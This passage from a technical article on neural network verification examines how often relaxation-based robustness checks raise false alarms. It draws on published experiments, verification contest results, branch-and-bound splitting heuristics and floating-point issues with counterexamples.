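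The rows for normal training are for one network tested at three radii. At least 62 per cent of its alarms were false at radius 0.02, and at most 46 per cent were false at radius 0.05. These bounds show that the share fell as the radius grew, even though the solver left 41 per cent of the images undecided at the larger radius. This makes sense because almost every image has a real counterexample within a large enough radius.

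The completed runs also show that the PGD attack misses some violations. At radius 0.1, on the network trained with the relaxation, PGD found counterexamples for 13.39 per cent of the images, but 14.45 per cent had them. Relying on PGD alone would have put the upper limit on the share of false alarms at 27 per cent instead of 21. On an adversarially trained network with one layer of 500 neurons, PGD missed at least a fifth of the violations known to exist.

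Salman and colleagues mainly studied the convex relaxation barrier, the limit on how tight the bounds can be when a method relaxes each neuron separately. They reached it by solving linear programs for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. On the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, this reduced the alarms from 71.34 to 61.59 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the exact solver achieved. Most of the known false alarms in this setting therefore could not be removed by any single-neuron method.

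Their second experiment measured the relaxation's looseness as a gap between two radii. For ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they looked for the largest radius at which the relaxation could still prove robustness and the smallest at which PGD could find a counterexample. The PGD radius was typically 1.5 to 5 times the provable one on MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times on those trained with the relaxation. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times the provable one for all networks. At a radius inside this gap, the relaxation raises an alarm and PGD finds no counterexample, so a tester using both still can't tell whether the alarm is false.

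### Which images count

Salman and colleagues count a misclassified image as an error at every radius. Each misclassified image therefore counts as an alarm, and the alarm is real because even the unaltered image violates the specification that its label be correct. The adversarially trained network misclassified 3.33 per cent of the images at radius 0.1. Leaving them out raises the range only slightly, from 52–77 to 54–81 per cent.

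Excluding misclassified images matters much more for networks trained with the relaxation at large radii, which lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. The one trained for radius 0.4 misclassified 68 per cent of the test images before any perturbation. Across the four networks trained and tested at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the share of false alarms appears to fall steadily, from 21 to 13, 10 and 5 per cent. Without the misclassified images, the shares are 27, 21, 25 and 24 per cent, with no clear trend. The apparent improvement comes mostly from the growing share of unaltered images that the networks misclassify.

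A low share of false alarms can even go with a nearly useless check. On the normally trained network at radius 0.05, at most 46 per cent of the alarms were false, which looks better than the result for adversarial training. But the cheap check proved only 0.61 per cent of the images robust, while the exact solver proved 5.96 per cent. So at least 90 per cent of the robust images raised an alarm. In general, if v per cent of all images really violate the specification, the share of robust images that raise an alarm is

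(u₁ − v) / (100 − v).

The true v is between the share with known counterexamples and the share that the exact solver could not prove, and these bounds give the ranges in the table's last column. A developer deciding whether to investigate an alarm needs the share of alarms that are false, while someone choosing a verifier for a network that is probably safe needs this second figure.

### A cascade of verifiers

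Maleki, Adibi and colleagues ran a cheap verifier and passed only the uncertified inputs to an expensive one. They call this a cascade, and its output contains just what the bracketing method requires. Their cheap verifier used a linear relaxation. The expensive one used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU h = max(0, z):

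h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables, which makes the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of all these variables to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of the actual products would be. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons' values, the method can capture some of the correlations that single-neuron relaxations lose.

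The experiment used two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The first had been trained with a penalty based on a semidefinite bound. At radius 0.1, the linear check certified 42 per cent of the inputs for this network, and the semidefinite check certified 88 per cent. The linear check therefore raised alarms on 58 per cent of the inputs, and at least 46 of those 58 percentage points were false alarms. The PGD attack succeeded on 10 per cent of the inputs, so at most 48 percentage points were false alarms. Between 79 and 83 per cent of the linear check's alarms were therefore false.

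The second network had been trained with a linear relaxation. The linear check certified 82 per cent of the inputs, and the semidefinite check certified 88 per cent. PGD succeeded on the remaining 12 per cent, so every input is settled. The linear check raised alarms on 18 per cent of the inputs, and exactly a third of those alarms, 6 percentage points, were false.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Maleki and colleagues do not state how many images they tested, but every share they give for a whole network is an even percentage, as it would be with a sample of 50. If the sample was 50, the first network had 29 alarms, of which 23 or 24 were false, and the second had 9, of which 3 were false. Random variation alone could then put the underlying share anywhere from roughly 60 to 90 per cent for the first network and from 12 to 65 per cent for the second. The second result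 is also suspect because the semidefinite check has identical certified shares and identical average run times, to a hundredth of a minute, for both networks at all four radii. A copied row of results seems more likely than such a close match between two differently trained networks.

On the first network, the share of alarms that were false fell at large radii, as it had in the 2019 data. It was 81 per cent at a radius of 0.15, 63 to 67 per cent at 0.2, and 26 to 33 per cent at 0.25.

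The result at 0.25 also shows why verifiers should be compared input by input rather than by their totals. The linear check certified 14 per cent of the inputs, the semidefinite check 22 per cent, and the cascade 36 per cent. The cascade's figure is the sum of the other two, so the two checks had no certified input in common. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on some inputs, so the method that is tighter in theory does not always do better in practice. The semidefinite total alone would give a lower limit of (86 − 78) / 86, or 9 per cent, on the share of the linear check's alarms that are false. Counting every input that either method certified raises that limit to 26 per cent.

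Clearing alarms this way was slow. The semidefinite check took an average of 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor, because it solves a separate problem, taking about 35 minutes, for each of up to nine wrong labels. The cascade reduced the average to 191 minutes on the first network, a saving of 42 per cent, because that share of images never reached the second stage. Each false alarm that the cascade cleared took about seven hours of computation.

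Maleki and colleagues then split the semidefinite check into stages, each with more constraints than the last. A version without the quadratic constraint or the two inequalities certified 42 per cent of the inputs. Restoring h ≥ 0 raised this to 88 per cent, at 152 minutes per image. Restoring the remaining constraints more than doubled the time and certified no further inputs. With staging, the cascade took 134 minutes per image, and skipping constraints that seemed unlikely to help reduced this to 111. At radius 0.25, where most images had to go through several stages, the staged cascade was slower than the full semidefinite check alone, taking 177 minutes rather than 156.

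### Results from the verification contests

The annual contest covers many more kinds of network. Its 16 main benchmarks in 2025 contained 2,699 cases. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of them, NeuralSAT 2,437, PyRAT 2,092, CORA 1,872, nnenum 1,596, SobolBox 1,439 and NNV 1,101. The winner, α,β-CROWN, left 124 cases (4.6 per cent) undecided. NNV left 1,598, some of them because it did not compete on every benchmark.

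In 2026 the main track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 cases. The results in Ladner and colleagues imply that α,β-CROWN, which won again, gave no correct answer on 209 cases, or 6.2 per cent. Small vision transformers, image classifiers that are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks, accounted for 77 of these.

The mix of cases depends on which benchmarks people proposed and which ones the competing teams voted to include, so these percentages do not estimate how often verification fails in use. The safeNLP benchmark alone supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 cases in 2025. It consists of sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the winner settled every case. Without safeNLP, the winner's undecided share rises from 4.6 to 7.7 per cent.

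Other benchmarks leave out the easy cases on purpose. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the proposers dropped every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. Those two benchmarks supplied 96 of the winner's 124 undecided cases in 2025. For the vision transformers, the proposers also dropped the images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, which left cases that are harder to settle in either direction.

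Such filtering can also hide mistakes. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 vision transformer cases, while another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 hold. If ACT is right, the other 77 were false alarms, but it would be rash to count them as such. Nobody has a counterexample to any of the 200, so the contest could not have exposed a wrong "holds", and ACT received penalties for several results on another benchmark.

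The share of false alarms can be calculated directly from the 2026 contest results for SuperSimple, a check that takes little compute. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN bounds, then α-CROWN bounds. In the table, every case that SuperSimple failed to prove counts as an alarm, and the other tools' proofs and counterexamples are used to determine which alarms are false. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so some of its failures may be due to timeouts rather than loose bounds.

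| Benchmark | Cases | Alarms | Proved by a stronger tool | Counterexample found | Undecided | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 30 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3% |
| SoundnessBench, 2026 version | 60 | 49 | 3 | 45 | 1 | 6–8% |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 919 | 257 | 662 | 0 | 28% |
| Sheared MNIST digits | 72 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 58% |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 132 | 85 | 47 | 0 | 64% |
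| ReluSplitter | 120 | 92 | 68 | 24 | 0 | 74% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 | 70–81% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 46 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 98% |

The share of alarms that are false ranges from 3 to 98 per cent for the same tool in the same contest. A verifier's false alarm rate therefore means little unless the networks and specifications are named.

Several of these figures result directly from how the proposers built their benchmarks. SuperSimple proved none of the TinyImageNet cases, which is unsurprising because the proposers had already removed those that CROWN can prove. ReluSplitter is meant to make true specifications harder to prove, and it does this by rewriting existing networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. SoundnessBench instead includes false specifications, with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find.

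The share of false alarms also depends on whether one counts alarms before or after the attack. On safeNLP, 28 per cent of SuperSimple's failed proofs were false alarms. Its PGD attack found all 662 violations, so all 257 cases that SuperSimple left as "unknown" were false alarms. On SoundnessBench, PGD found none of the 45 known counterexamples. A tester with only PGD would have had to put the upper limit on the share of false alarms at 100 per cent, when the true share was at most 8 per cent.

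### Controllers

The contests also include networks that control physical systems. One 2026 benchmark tests a controller for a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, along with a Lyapunov function meant to certify its stability. Each of its 80 cases covers a randomly chosen ring of states. Two tools settled all of them, finding that 68 specifications hold and 12 do not. PyRAT, which came third in the contest overall, proved none and found 8 counterexamples. If an engineer had treated each missing proof as an alarm, PyRAT would have raised 80 alarms, of which 68, or 85 per cent, would have been false.

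A 2025 benchmark, cersyve, checks safety certificates for control tasks over their whole state space instead of a small region. The certificates hold in 6 of its 12 cases. α,β-CROWN and CORA proved all 6, NeuralSAT proved 4, and PyRAT proved 2. NNV proved none, so half of its 12 alarms were false. Both benchmarks need only one-step checks, so neither measures the error that accumulates over many steps.

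The bracketing method becomes unreliable on a third benchmark, which covers adaptive cruise control and has 50 cases. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one case counts as both proved and violated. The 2026 rules gave credit for a counterexample even if its output missed the specification by up to 0.0001. For a case that close to the boundary, whether the alarm counts as false can depend on rounding.

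### Results without filtering

Konstantin Kaulen, a co-organiser of the contest, ran α,β-CROWN on the 60,000 robustness questions mentioned earlier before selecting a benchmark from them. The results give the closest thing to an unfiltered rate, because the questions cover 10,000 test images per network with no easy cases removed. The share of alarms that are false could be as low as zero, since no stronger verifier was available to show that any of them were false. It is at most the share that timed out, because every other alarm ended in a counterexample.

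The upper limit on the share of false alarms varies widely, even between networks with the same architecture. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 2/255 classified 85.37 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 60.28 per cent robust. This left alarms on 25.09 per cent of the images, which were classified correctly but not proved robust. Timeouts made up 14.33 points of this, assuming that they all fell on correctly classified images, since a misclassified image is already a counterexample. Up to 57 per cent of the alarms could therefore be false. For the version trained and tested at 8/255, timeouts made up only 1.32 of 23.14 points, so at most 6 per cent of the alarms could be false.

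Kaulen then chose 60 of the questions for the contest, ten per network, deliberately including three timeouts in each ten. Timeouts make up 5 per cent of the original questions but 30 per cent of the benchmark, so treating the benchmark as a random sample would make the verifier's failure rate look six times as high as it is.

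## Testing an alarm and tightening the analysis

When a relaxed check fails to prove a specification, it can usually name the input at which its bound is worst. That input is a candidate counterexample, and running the real network on it is quick. If the candidate turns out to be spurious, it still shows where the bounds are too loose. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, build a complete verifier on this idea. With an attack added, the procedure is as follows:

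1. Run the real network on the candidate. If the output violates the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise, search the other allowed inputs for a violation with a PGD attack.
3. If the attack finds nothing, tighten the bounds or split the problem into smaller ones, and check again.
4. Repeat until every part has a proof, some input violates the specification, or time runs out.

A full proof shows that the alarm was false, and a violation confirms that it was real, at least for the specification as written. Many tools run the attack before they compute any bounds, because if it finds a violation, no further analysis is needed.

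### Running the candidate and searching for others

The example network computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, and the specification requires y ≤ 0.6. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75, at x = 0.5. The real network outputs 0.5 there, so this candidate counterexample is spurious.

Other inputs could still violate the specification. A PGD attack searches for them by starting somewhere in the allowed set and repeatedly moving the input a short distance in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. Starting from x = 0.2, the attack reaches x = 0.5, where y is 0.5, and stops because the output is flat beyond that point. Starting from x = −0.5, it never moves, because both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero. Even if the specification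 were y ≤ 0.4, which every x above 0.4 violates, the attack would miss those violations from the second start. Attacks therefore use many random starts.

Even a very thorough attack can miss a violation. *SoundnessBench* trained networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer at every nearby input that PGD had found in the previous 300 rounds of training. It limited how wrong the chosen answers could be, since a large error would have left a slope for the attack to follow. It kept only the 206 counterexamples that survived 1,000 PGD starts of 5,000 steps each, as well as AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks. In two networks examined more closely, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 in an allowed region of radius 0.5, and 0.00073 in one of radius 0.2. Few ordinary networks will have violations this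 well hidden, but a failed attack cannot rule them out.

How to search depends partly on the number of inputs a network has. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, begins by simulating a fixed number of inputs instead of running PGD. In the 2026 contest results that Ladner and colleagues report, NNV found all 47 violations among the ACAS Xu cases, where the networks have five inputs, while SuperSimple's PGD attack found 38. NNV also has an exact analysis, which may have supplied some of the 47. SuperSimple found more violations on the image classifiers, with 33 to NNV's 12 on CIFAR-100, which has 3,072 inputs, and 35 to NNV's 10 on TinyImageNet, which has 9,408. Simulated inputs can cover five dimensions fairly well, but a search in thousands of dimensions needs gradients to guide it.

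### Splitting the problem

Neither running the candidate nor attacking the system can show that an alarm is false. To show that, the verifier needs tighter bounds, which it usually gets by branch and bound.

In the worked network, one split at x = 0 is enough to show that the alarm was false. On the left half, from −1 to 0, both ReLUs are inactive, so y is exactly 0. On the right half, from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is always active, so h₁ is exactly x. The second ReLU is still unstable, but the triangle requires h₂ to be at least 0 and at least x − 0.5, so y is at most x − max(0, x − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5. Both halves satisfy y ≤ 0.6, so the specification holds. The proof took three checks, including the failed first attempt.

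Interval arithmetic needs many more. It proves the left half and the range from 0 to 0.5 without splitting either further. Between 0.5 and 1, however, its bound on a piece of width w is as high as 0.5 + w, so it needs pieces no wider than 0.1. If the verifier always cuts a piece in half, it ends up with ten pieces after 19 checks. Each check takes much less computation than a linear program, so the extra checks do not make interval arithmetic the slower method.

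Splitting the input range works well for networks with few inputs. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for a CIFAR image would give 2³⁰⁷². For images, verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead. One subproblem requires the ReLU's input to be at least 0, and the other requires it to be below 0. The ReLU is linear within each subproblem, so it contributes no error. In the worked network, splitting on h₁ is the same as splitting x at 0.

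If k ReLUs are unstable, the verifier can need up to 2ᵏ subproblems before the network is linear on every part, so branch and bound can run out of time even though it is complete. NP-completeness does not imply that the difficulty of verification must grow exponentially with the size of the network, though papers on verification often say that it must.

In practice most subproblems need far fewer splits. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, but SuperSimple never splits. α,β-CROWN proved 85 true ACAS Xu specifications that SuperSimple did not. Splitting probably explains most of this difference, although α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor and other ways to tighten its bounds.

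### Choosing where to split

A poor choice of ReLU can more than double the work, even in the example network. Suppose the verifier splits on h₂ first and keeps its original range for x when it draws the triangle for h₁. Where h₂ is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and the bound on y is still 0.75. The bound is also 0.75 where h₂ is active. The verifier then has to split both subproblems on h₁, for a total of seven checks instead of three.

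Recomputing the ranges after each split avoids the problem. If the verifier uses the fact that x is at most 0.5, the upper line for h₁ becomes (x + 1)/3, the bound falls to 0.5, and splitting on h₂ works as well as splitting on h₁. The α,β-CROWN developers added a step of this kind in 2025 and report in Kaulen and colleagues that it more than halved both problem size and running time when they verified Lyapunov functions.

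Common rules for choosing which ReLU to split use the width of its input range or its average influence on the result. Width doesn't distinguish h₁ from h₂ here, because both have input ranges of width 2. The spurious candidate at x = 0.5 is more useful, because the whole error there comes from h₁, so h₁ is the ReLU to split.

Li, Song and Li turned this reasoning into a general rule, and they give an example in which splitting the neuron with the wider input range is the worse choice. Neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, and both affect the output equally. A rule based on width would split A. At the spurious candidate, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The upper line for A, 0.9z + 1.8, gives 9 where the ReLU gives 8, an error of 1. The upper line for B, 0.5z + 2, gives 2 where the ReLU gives 0, an error of 2. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error at that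 point.

The method needs a candidate for every subproblem, and a graphics processor can be handling thousands of subproblems at once. A linear program would find the exact worst point of the relaxation, but linear programming solvers typically run on the main processor and would delay the rest of the computation. A PGD attack is faster, but when it fails it returns a point that satisfies the specification and gives no information about the relaxation. Li, Song and Li instead get the candidate from the linear bound that the verifier has already computed, which requires almost no extra computation. If the verifier has shown that the safety margin m(x) ≥ w·x + b on a box, the candidate is the corner of the box where w·x + b is lowest. For each input k, that corner takes the lower limit if w_k is zero or positive and the upper limit if w_k is negative.

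A corner can be a worse guide than the exact point, though. With the lower line for h₂ set to zero, the linear bound in the worked network is 0.5x + 0.5, which is highest at x = 1. The upper line for h₁ is exact there, while the lower line for h₂ gives 0 instead of 0.5. A verifier using this corner would therefore split h₂, which can lead to seven checks. The shortcut still seems to help on larger problems. Li, Song and Li added their rule to α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with established rules.

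### Choosing which subproblem comes first

Branch and bound normally visits subproblems in the order it created them. Oliva, a tool developed by Zhang and colleagues, first visits those most likely to contain a real counterexample. It ranks them by how far the relaxed bound falls short of a proof and by how many splits produced them. A subproblem produced by many splits has less approximation error, so a bound that still falls short is stronger evidence of a real violation.

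In the paper's example, a small network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must be at least −2.5. The first relaxed check falls short of a proof by 2.1, and its candidate counterexample is spurious. After one split, the checks on the two subproblems fall short by 1.8 and 2. The standard method splits both subproblems and finds a genuine counterexample after seven checks in total. Oliva first splits the subproblem that fell short by 2 and needs five checks.

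A ranking can also direct the search to the wrong subproblems, so Zhang and colleagues made a second version based on simulated annealing. It often accepts subproblems that look unpromising early on, but does so less often as the search continues. Because the choices are random, another run can find a counterexample that the first run missed.

On 690 problems involving five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains were greatest for violated specifications. This is expected, because one counterexample ends the search, but if the specification holds, the verifier must prove every subproblem regardless of order. Oliva therefore confirms genuine alarms sooner but does little to clear false ones. Clearing those requires tighter bounds or better splits.

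### Tightening without a split

A verifier can also narrow down where a violation could be. Any real violation must lie in the part of the relaxation where the output breaks the condition, so the verifier can recompute its bounds for that part alone. DeepSRGR, a tool from 2021, refines this "spurious region" with linear programs until it is empty or the refinement stops helping.

For the worked network, this means adding the constraint y > 0.6 to the triangle relaxation. When x is at most 0.5, the upper bound on y is (x + 1)/2, which exceeds 0.6 only if x is above 0.2. When x is larger, the bound is 1 − 0.5x, which exceeds 0.6 only if x is below 0.8. A violation would therefore need x between 0.2 and 0.8. The first ReLU is always active in that range, so h₁ = x, and the new upper bound on y is 0.5. This contradicts y > 0.6, so the verifier has proved the specification without splitting. The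 method works best when the original bound is only slightly above the limit, because the region left to examine is then small.

### Starting from a smaller network

The methods so far keep the network and relax its ReLUs. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) instead replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower, so a proof for the smaller network also covers the original.

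Their method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign and can affect the final output in only one direction. The network computes the same function as before, but neurons of the same type in the same layer can now be merged safely. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. A complete verifier then checks the small network. If it returns a counterexample, the method runs the original network on it. If the counterexample is spurious, the method undoes some of the merges, chosen to rule out that counterexample, and tries again. On ACAS Xu, this was faster in most cases than running the same verifier, Marabou, on the original network.

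*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with two hidden neurons to show that merging too much can waste time. The neurons multiply the input by 10 and by 1, and the output adds 3 times the first and 4 times the second, so a positive input x gives 34x. The specification requires the output to stay at or below 800 for x between 20 and 21, and it holds because the highest output is 714. To merge the two neurons, the method takes the larger incoming weight, 10, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 7, so the smaller network computes 70x. At x = 20 the smaller network gives 1,400 but the original gives only 680, so the counterexample is spurious. Undoing the only merge restores the original network, so verifying it directly would have been faster.

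Cohen and colleagues therefore change the limit along with the network. If the smaller network's output is always at least d higher than the original's, the limit can rise by d without making the proof unsound. In their example d is 1,400 − 714 = 686, which raises the limit to 1,486. The smaller network's highest output is 1,470, so the proof now succeeds.

This calculation uses the original network's highest output, 714, which already proves the specification. The method saves work only if d can be found without first bounding the original output. In this example, d is easy to find because the difference between the two networks is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720. Cohen and colleagues report that on ACAS Xu and MNIST, adjusting the limit let them verify significantly more specifications in the allotted time, with far fewer refinement steps.

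### Combining methods in stages

NNV combines several of these ideas. After testing simulated inputs, it encloses the network's outputs with a coarse relaxation. If that proves nothing, it uses a tighter relaxation, with zonotopes to decide quickly which ReLUs are stable. Finally, if the network is small enough, it computes the exact set of outputs. It stops at the first proof or at the time limit. The developers choose the starting stage for each benchmark because a coarse first pass wastes time on problems where it never succeeds.

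The same arithmetic applies to this choice as to Maleki and Adibi's cascade of verifiers. Suppose a fast stage takes time c₁ and settles a share s of the cases, and the next stage takes time c₂. The fast stage adds c₁ to every case and saves c₂ in a share s of them, so it saves time overall if c₁ < s·c₂. If the fast stage takes one second and the next takes 100, it saves time as long as it settles more than one case in a hundred.

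| Method | Can show that an alarm is | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Running the candidate | genuine | always, since it takes one run of the network |
| Sampling inputs | genuine | the network has few inputs |
| PGD attack | genuine | the network has many inputs and useful gradients |
| Recomputing bounds for the suspicious region | false | the first bound missed by a small amount |
| Splitting the input range | either | the network has few inputs |
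| Splitting on ReLUs | either | the network has many inputs but few unstable ReLUs |
| Merging neurons | either | the output stays well within the limit |

NNV also has a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to estimate a range that holds with a stated probability. It can handle larger networks than the other stages. Because the guarantee is only probabilistic, a favourable result is evidence that the alarm was false but does not prove it.

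### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

A counterexample settles whether an alarm is real only if the network produces the same violation on every machine that runs it. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. The contest rules require a tool that claims a violation to prove it, so a claim could be rejected even though the violation was real on the hardware where the tool found it.

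The organisers dealt with this by publishing two sets of results. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the specification, with no numerical tolerance, when they run the network. The other also accepts counterexamples that miss by up to one millionth.

| Tool | "Holds" answers, exact rule | "Holds" answers, with tolerance | Incorrect results, exact rule | Incorrect results, with tolerance |
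|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance raises the total number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. For every tool, the rise in incorrect results equals the fall in "holds" answers, and the number of "violated" answers does not change. The 433 extra errors are therefore claims of safety that another tool's borderline counterexample overturned, not false alarms.

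Not all of those claims were wrong, either. SobolBox made 382 of them, and some of these were probably mistaken because its "holds" answers rest on sampling. The remaining 51 are harder to judge because a tolerance changes what counts as a counterexample. In the worked network, the specification y ≤ 0.5 holds exactly, but with a tolerance of one millionth, every input from 0.5 to 1 would count as a counterexample, and a correct proof would count as an error.

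For 2026, the organisers fixed the version of the software that runs the network and published their evaluation platform so that anyone can repeat a check. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit could still change category on a different system. The machine that matters to a developer is the one that will run the deployed network. Recording how far a counterexample exceeds the limit also helps, because a violation of 0.1 will normally persist on different hardware, while one of a ten-millionth may not.

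The label "incorrect result" also covers different kinds of error in the 2026 results. On the benchmark of sheared digits, 64 specifications hold and 8 do not. The tool ACT proved all 64 and received 7 penalties, so all 7 penalties must concern violated specifications. In each case, ACT either wrongly declared the specification safe or supplied an unusable counterexample, so none of the 7 was a false alarm.

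Most of Agate's 955 incorrect results were also not false alarms. It received 661 penalties on the safeNLP sentence classifiers, where 662 specifications are violated, and 17 penalties on a benchmark that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, where 17 are violated. Agate had apparently found nearly every violation but corrupted the counterexamples when it wrote them out, which fits its developer's account of the bug. Some of its reports were false, however. It received 15 penalties on a power-grid benchmark of 69 cases, and α,β-CROWN proved that the specification holds in 62 of them. At most 7 of the penalties can therefore concern violated specifications, so at least 8 were for violations that do not exist.

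### When the proof is wrong

Triage can also make the more dangerous mistake of dismissing a genuine alarm because of a faulty proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases on ordinary trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the complete verifier MIPVerify. They took an image that MIPVerify could prove robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded, so that reducing the brightness by a further ten-millionth would have made it fail. Somewhere near this image is an input for which the correct label scores only slightly higher than another label. Jia and Rinard made tiny random changes to that input until rounding errors changed the real network's answer.

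They repeated this for several of the ways the machine-learning library PyTorch computes the same layer on CPUs and GPUs. Each has its own rounding errors, so each needs its own counterexamples. Such borderline images exist for practically any classifier. As an input changes gradually from one the network classifies robustly to one it misclassifies, the worst-case margin moves continuously from positive to negative, passing through every small positive value.

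More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not fully solve the problem, because the network's own output can depend on the order of its calculations. Szász and colleagues give the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in a common 64-bit format, with rounding downwards. Adding from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. A verifier that cancels first computes a range containing only 1, the correct answer in exact arithmetic, but a machine that adds from left to right will output 0.

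A comfortable margin protects against ordinary rounding. The output of the network in the worked example never exceeds 0.5, and rounding will not push it past 0.6. But a developer who relies on a margin has to know how large the rounding errors in the deployed network can get. No margin protects against the networks that Szász and colleagues built to behave differently on particular machines.

Programming errors can cause wrong proofs far from the borderline. *SoundnessBench* showed this by running four verifiers on its specifications with hidden counterexamples, so every "holds" was wrong. When splitting on ReLUs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly proved all ten such specifications for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly proved 29 specifications on three other networks. PyRAT and the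 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could run the vision transformers, which accounted for 19 of the 29.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that assumed neighbouring patches never overlap and silently computed wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Before the fix, using NeuralSAT to confirm a proof from α,β-CROWN on these networks would have repeated the error. A second verifier is a good test of the first only if they use different code to compute the bounds.

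A simpler test is to run the network on many inputs and check whether any output falls outside the computed bounds. ACT does this automatically. In the worked network, an upper bound of 0.4 would fail as soon as the test tried x = 0.7. The test catches a wrong bound only if a sampled input produces an output outside it, so it would probably miss the hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*.

A tool's report that a specification holds can be wrong even when nobody has a counterexample. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported that every specification in the vision transformer benchmark holds, and no other tool could refute any of them. Its proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. For the same reason, the 77 vision transformer cases from 2026 that ACT reported as holding but α,β-CROWN could not prove should stay undecided.

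## Alarms that come from the specification, not from the bounds

A verifier with perfect bounds can still raise an alarm that an engineer would dismiss. For example, the specification for the worked network, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), might require y ≤ 0.4 for every x between −1 and 1. The network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, which is a genuine counterexample. But if x comes from a sensor that never reads above 0.3, the output never exceeds 0.3 in use. Restricting the specification to x between −1 and 0.3 removes the alarm, whereas tighter bounds would not, because the exact maximum over the original range is 0.5.

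Here the written input set overapproximates the inputs that can occur. The condition on the output can also be too strict. If the machine that receives y works safely with any value up to 0.6, a limit of 0.4 rules out harmless outputs. In both cases, a proof of the written specification also covers the intended one, but a violation of the written specification may not matter. Running the network exposes a spurious counterexample caused by loose bounds, but not this kind of error, because the real network does violate the written specification. The alarm is therefore not strictly a false alarm, and "expert-rejected counterexample" is a more accurate name for it.

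The verification contest rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe do not require checking whether a counterexample's input could ever occur.

### Digits that look like another digit

Local robustness specifications for image classifiers can produce alarms of this kind. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 for which α,β-CROWN found a nearby image that the network classifies as a 6. The altered image looks like a 6, so a person would hardly call the answer a mistake.

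To count such cases, they define an oracle O that gives the set of labels an expert would accept for an image. They call a counterexample x′ a "false positive" if the network's label for x′ is in O(x′), and a "true positive" otherwise. Having experts label thousands of images was impractical, so they used an ensemble of other classifiers as the oracle, with nine classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. The ensemble accepts a label if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, choose it. If no label has enough votes, the threshold drops until one does.

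They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks per dataset, starting from 1,000 randomly selected images for each dataset.

| Network | Radius | Counterexamples | Ensemble accepts the network's label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
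| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 615 | 12 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
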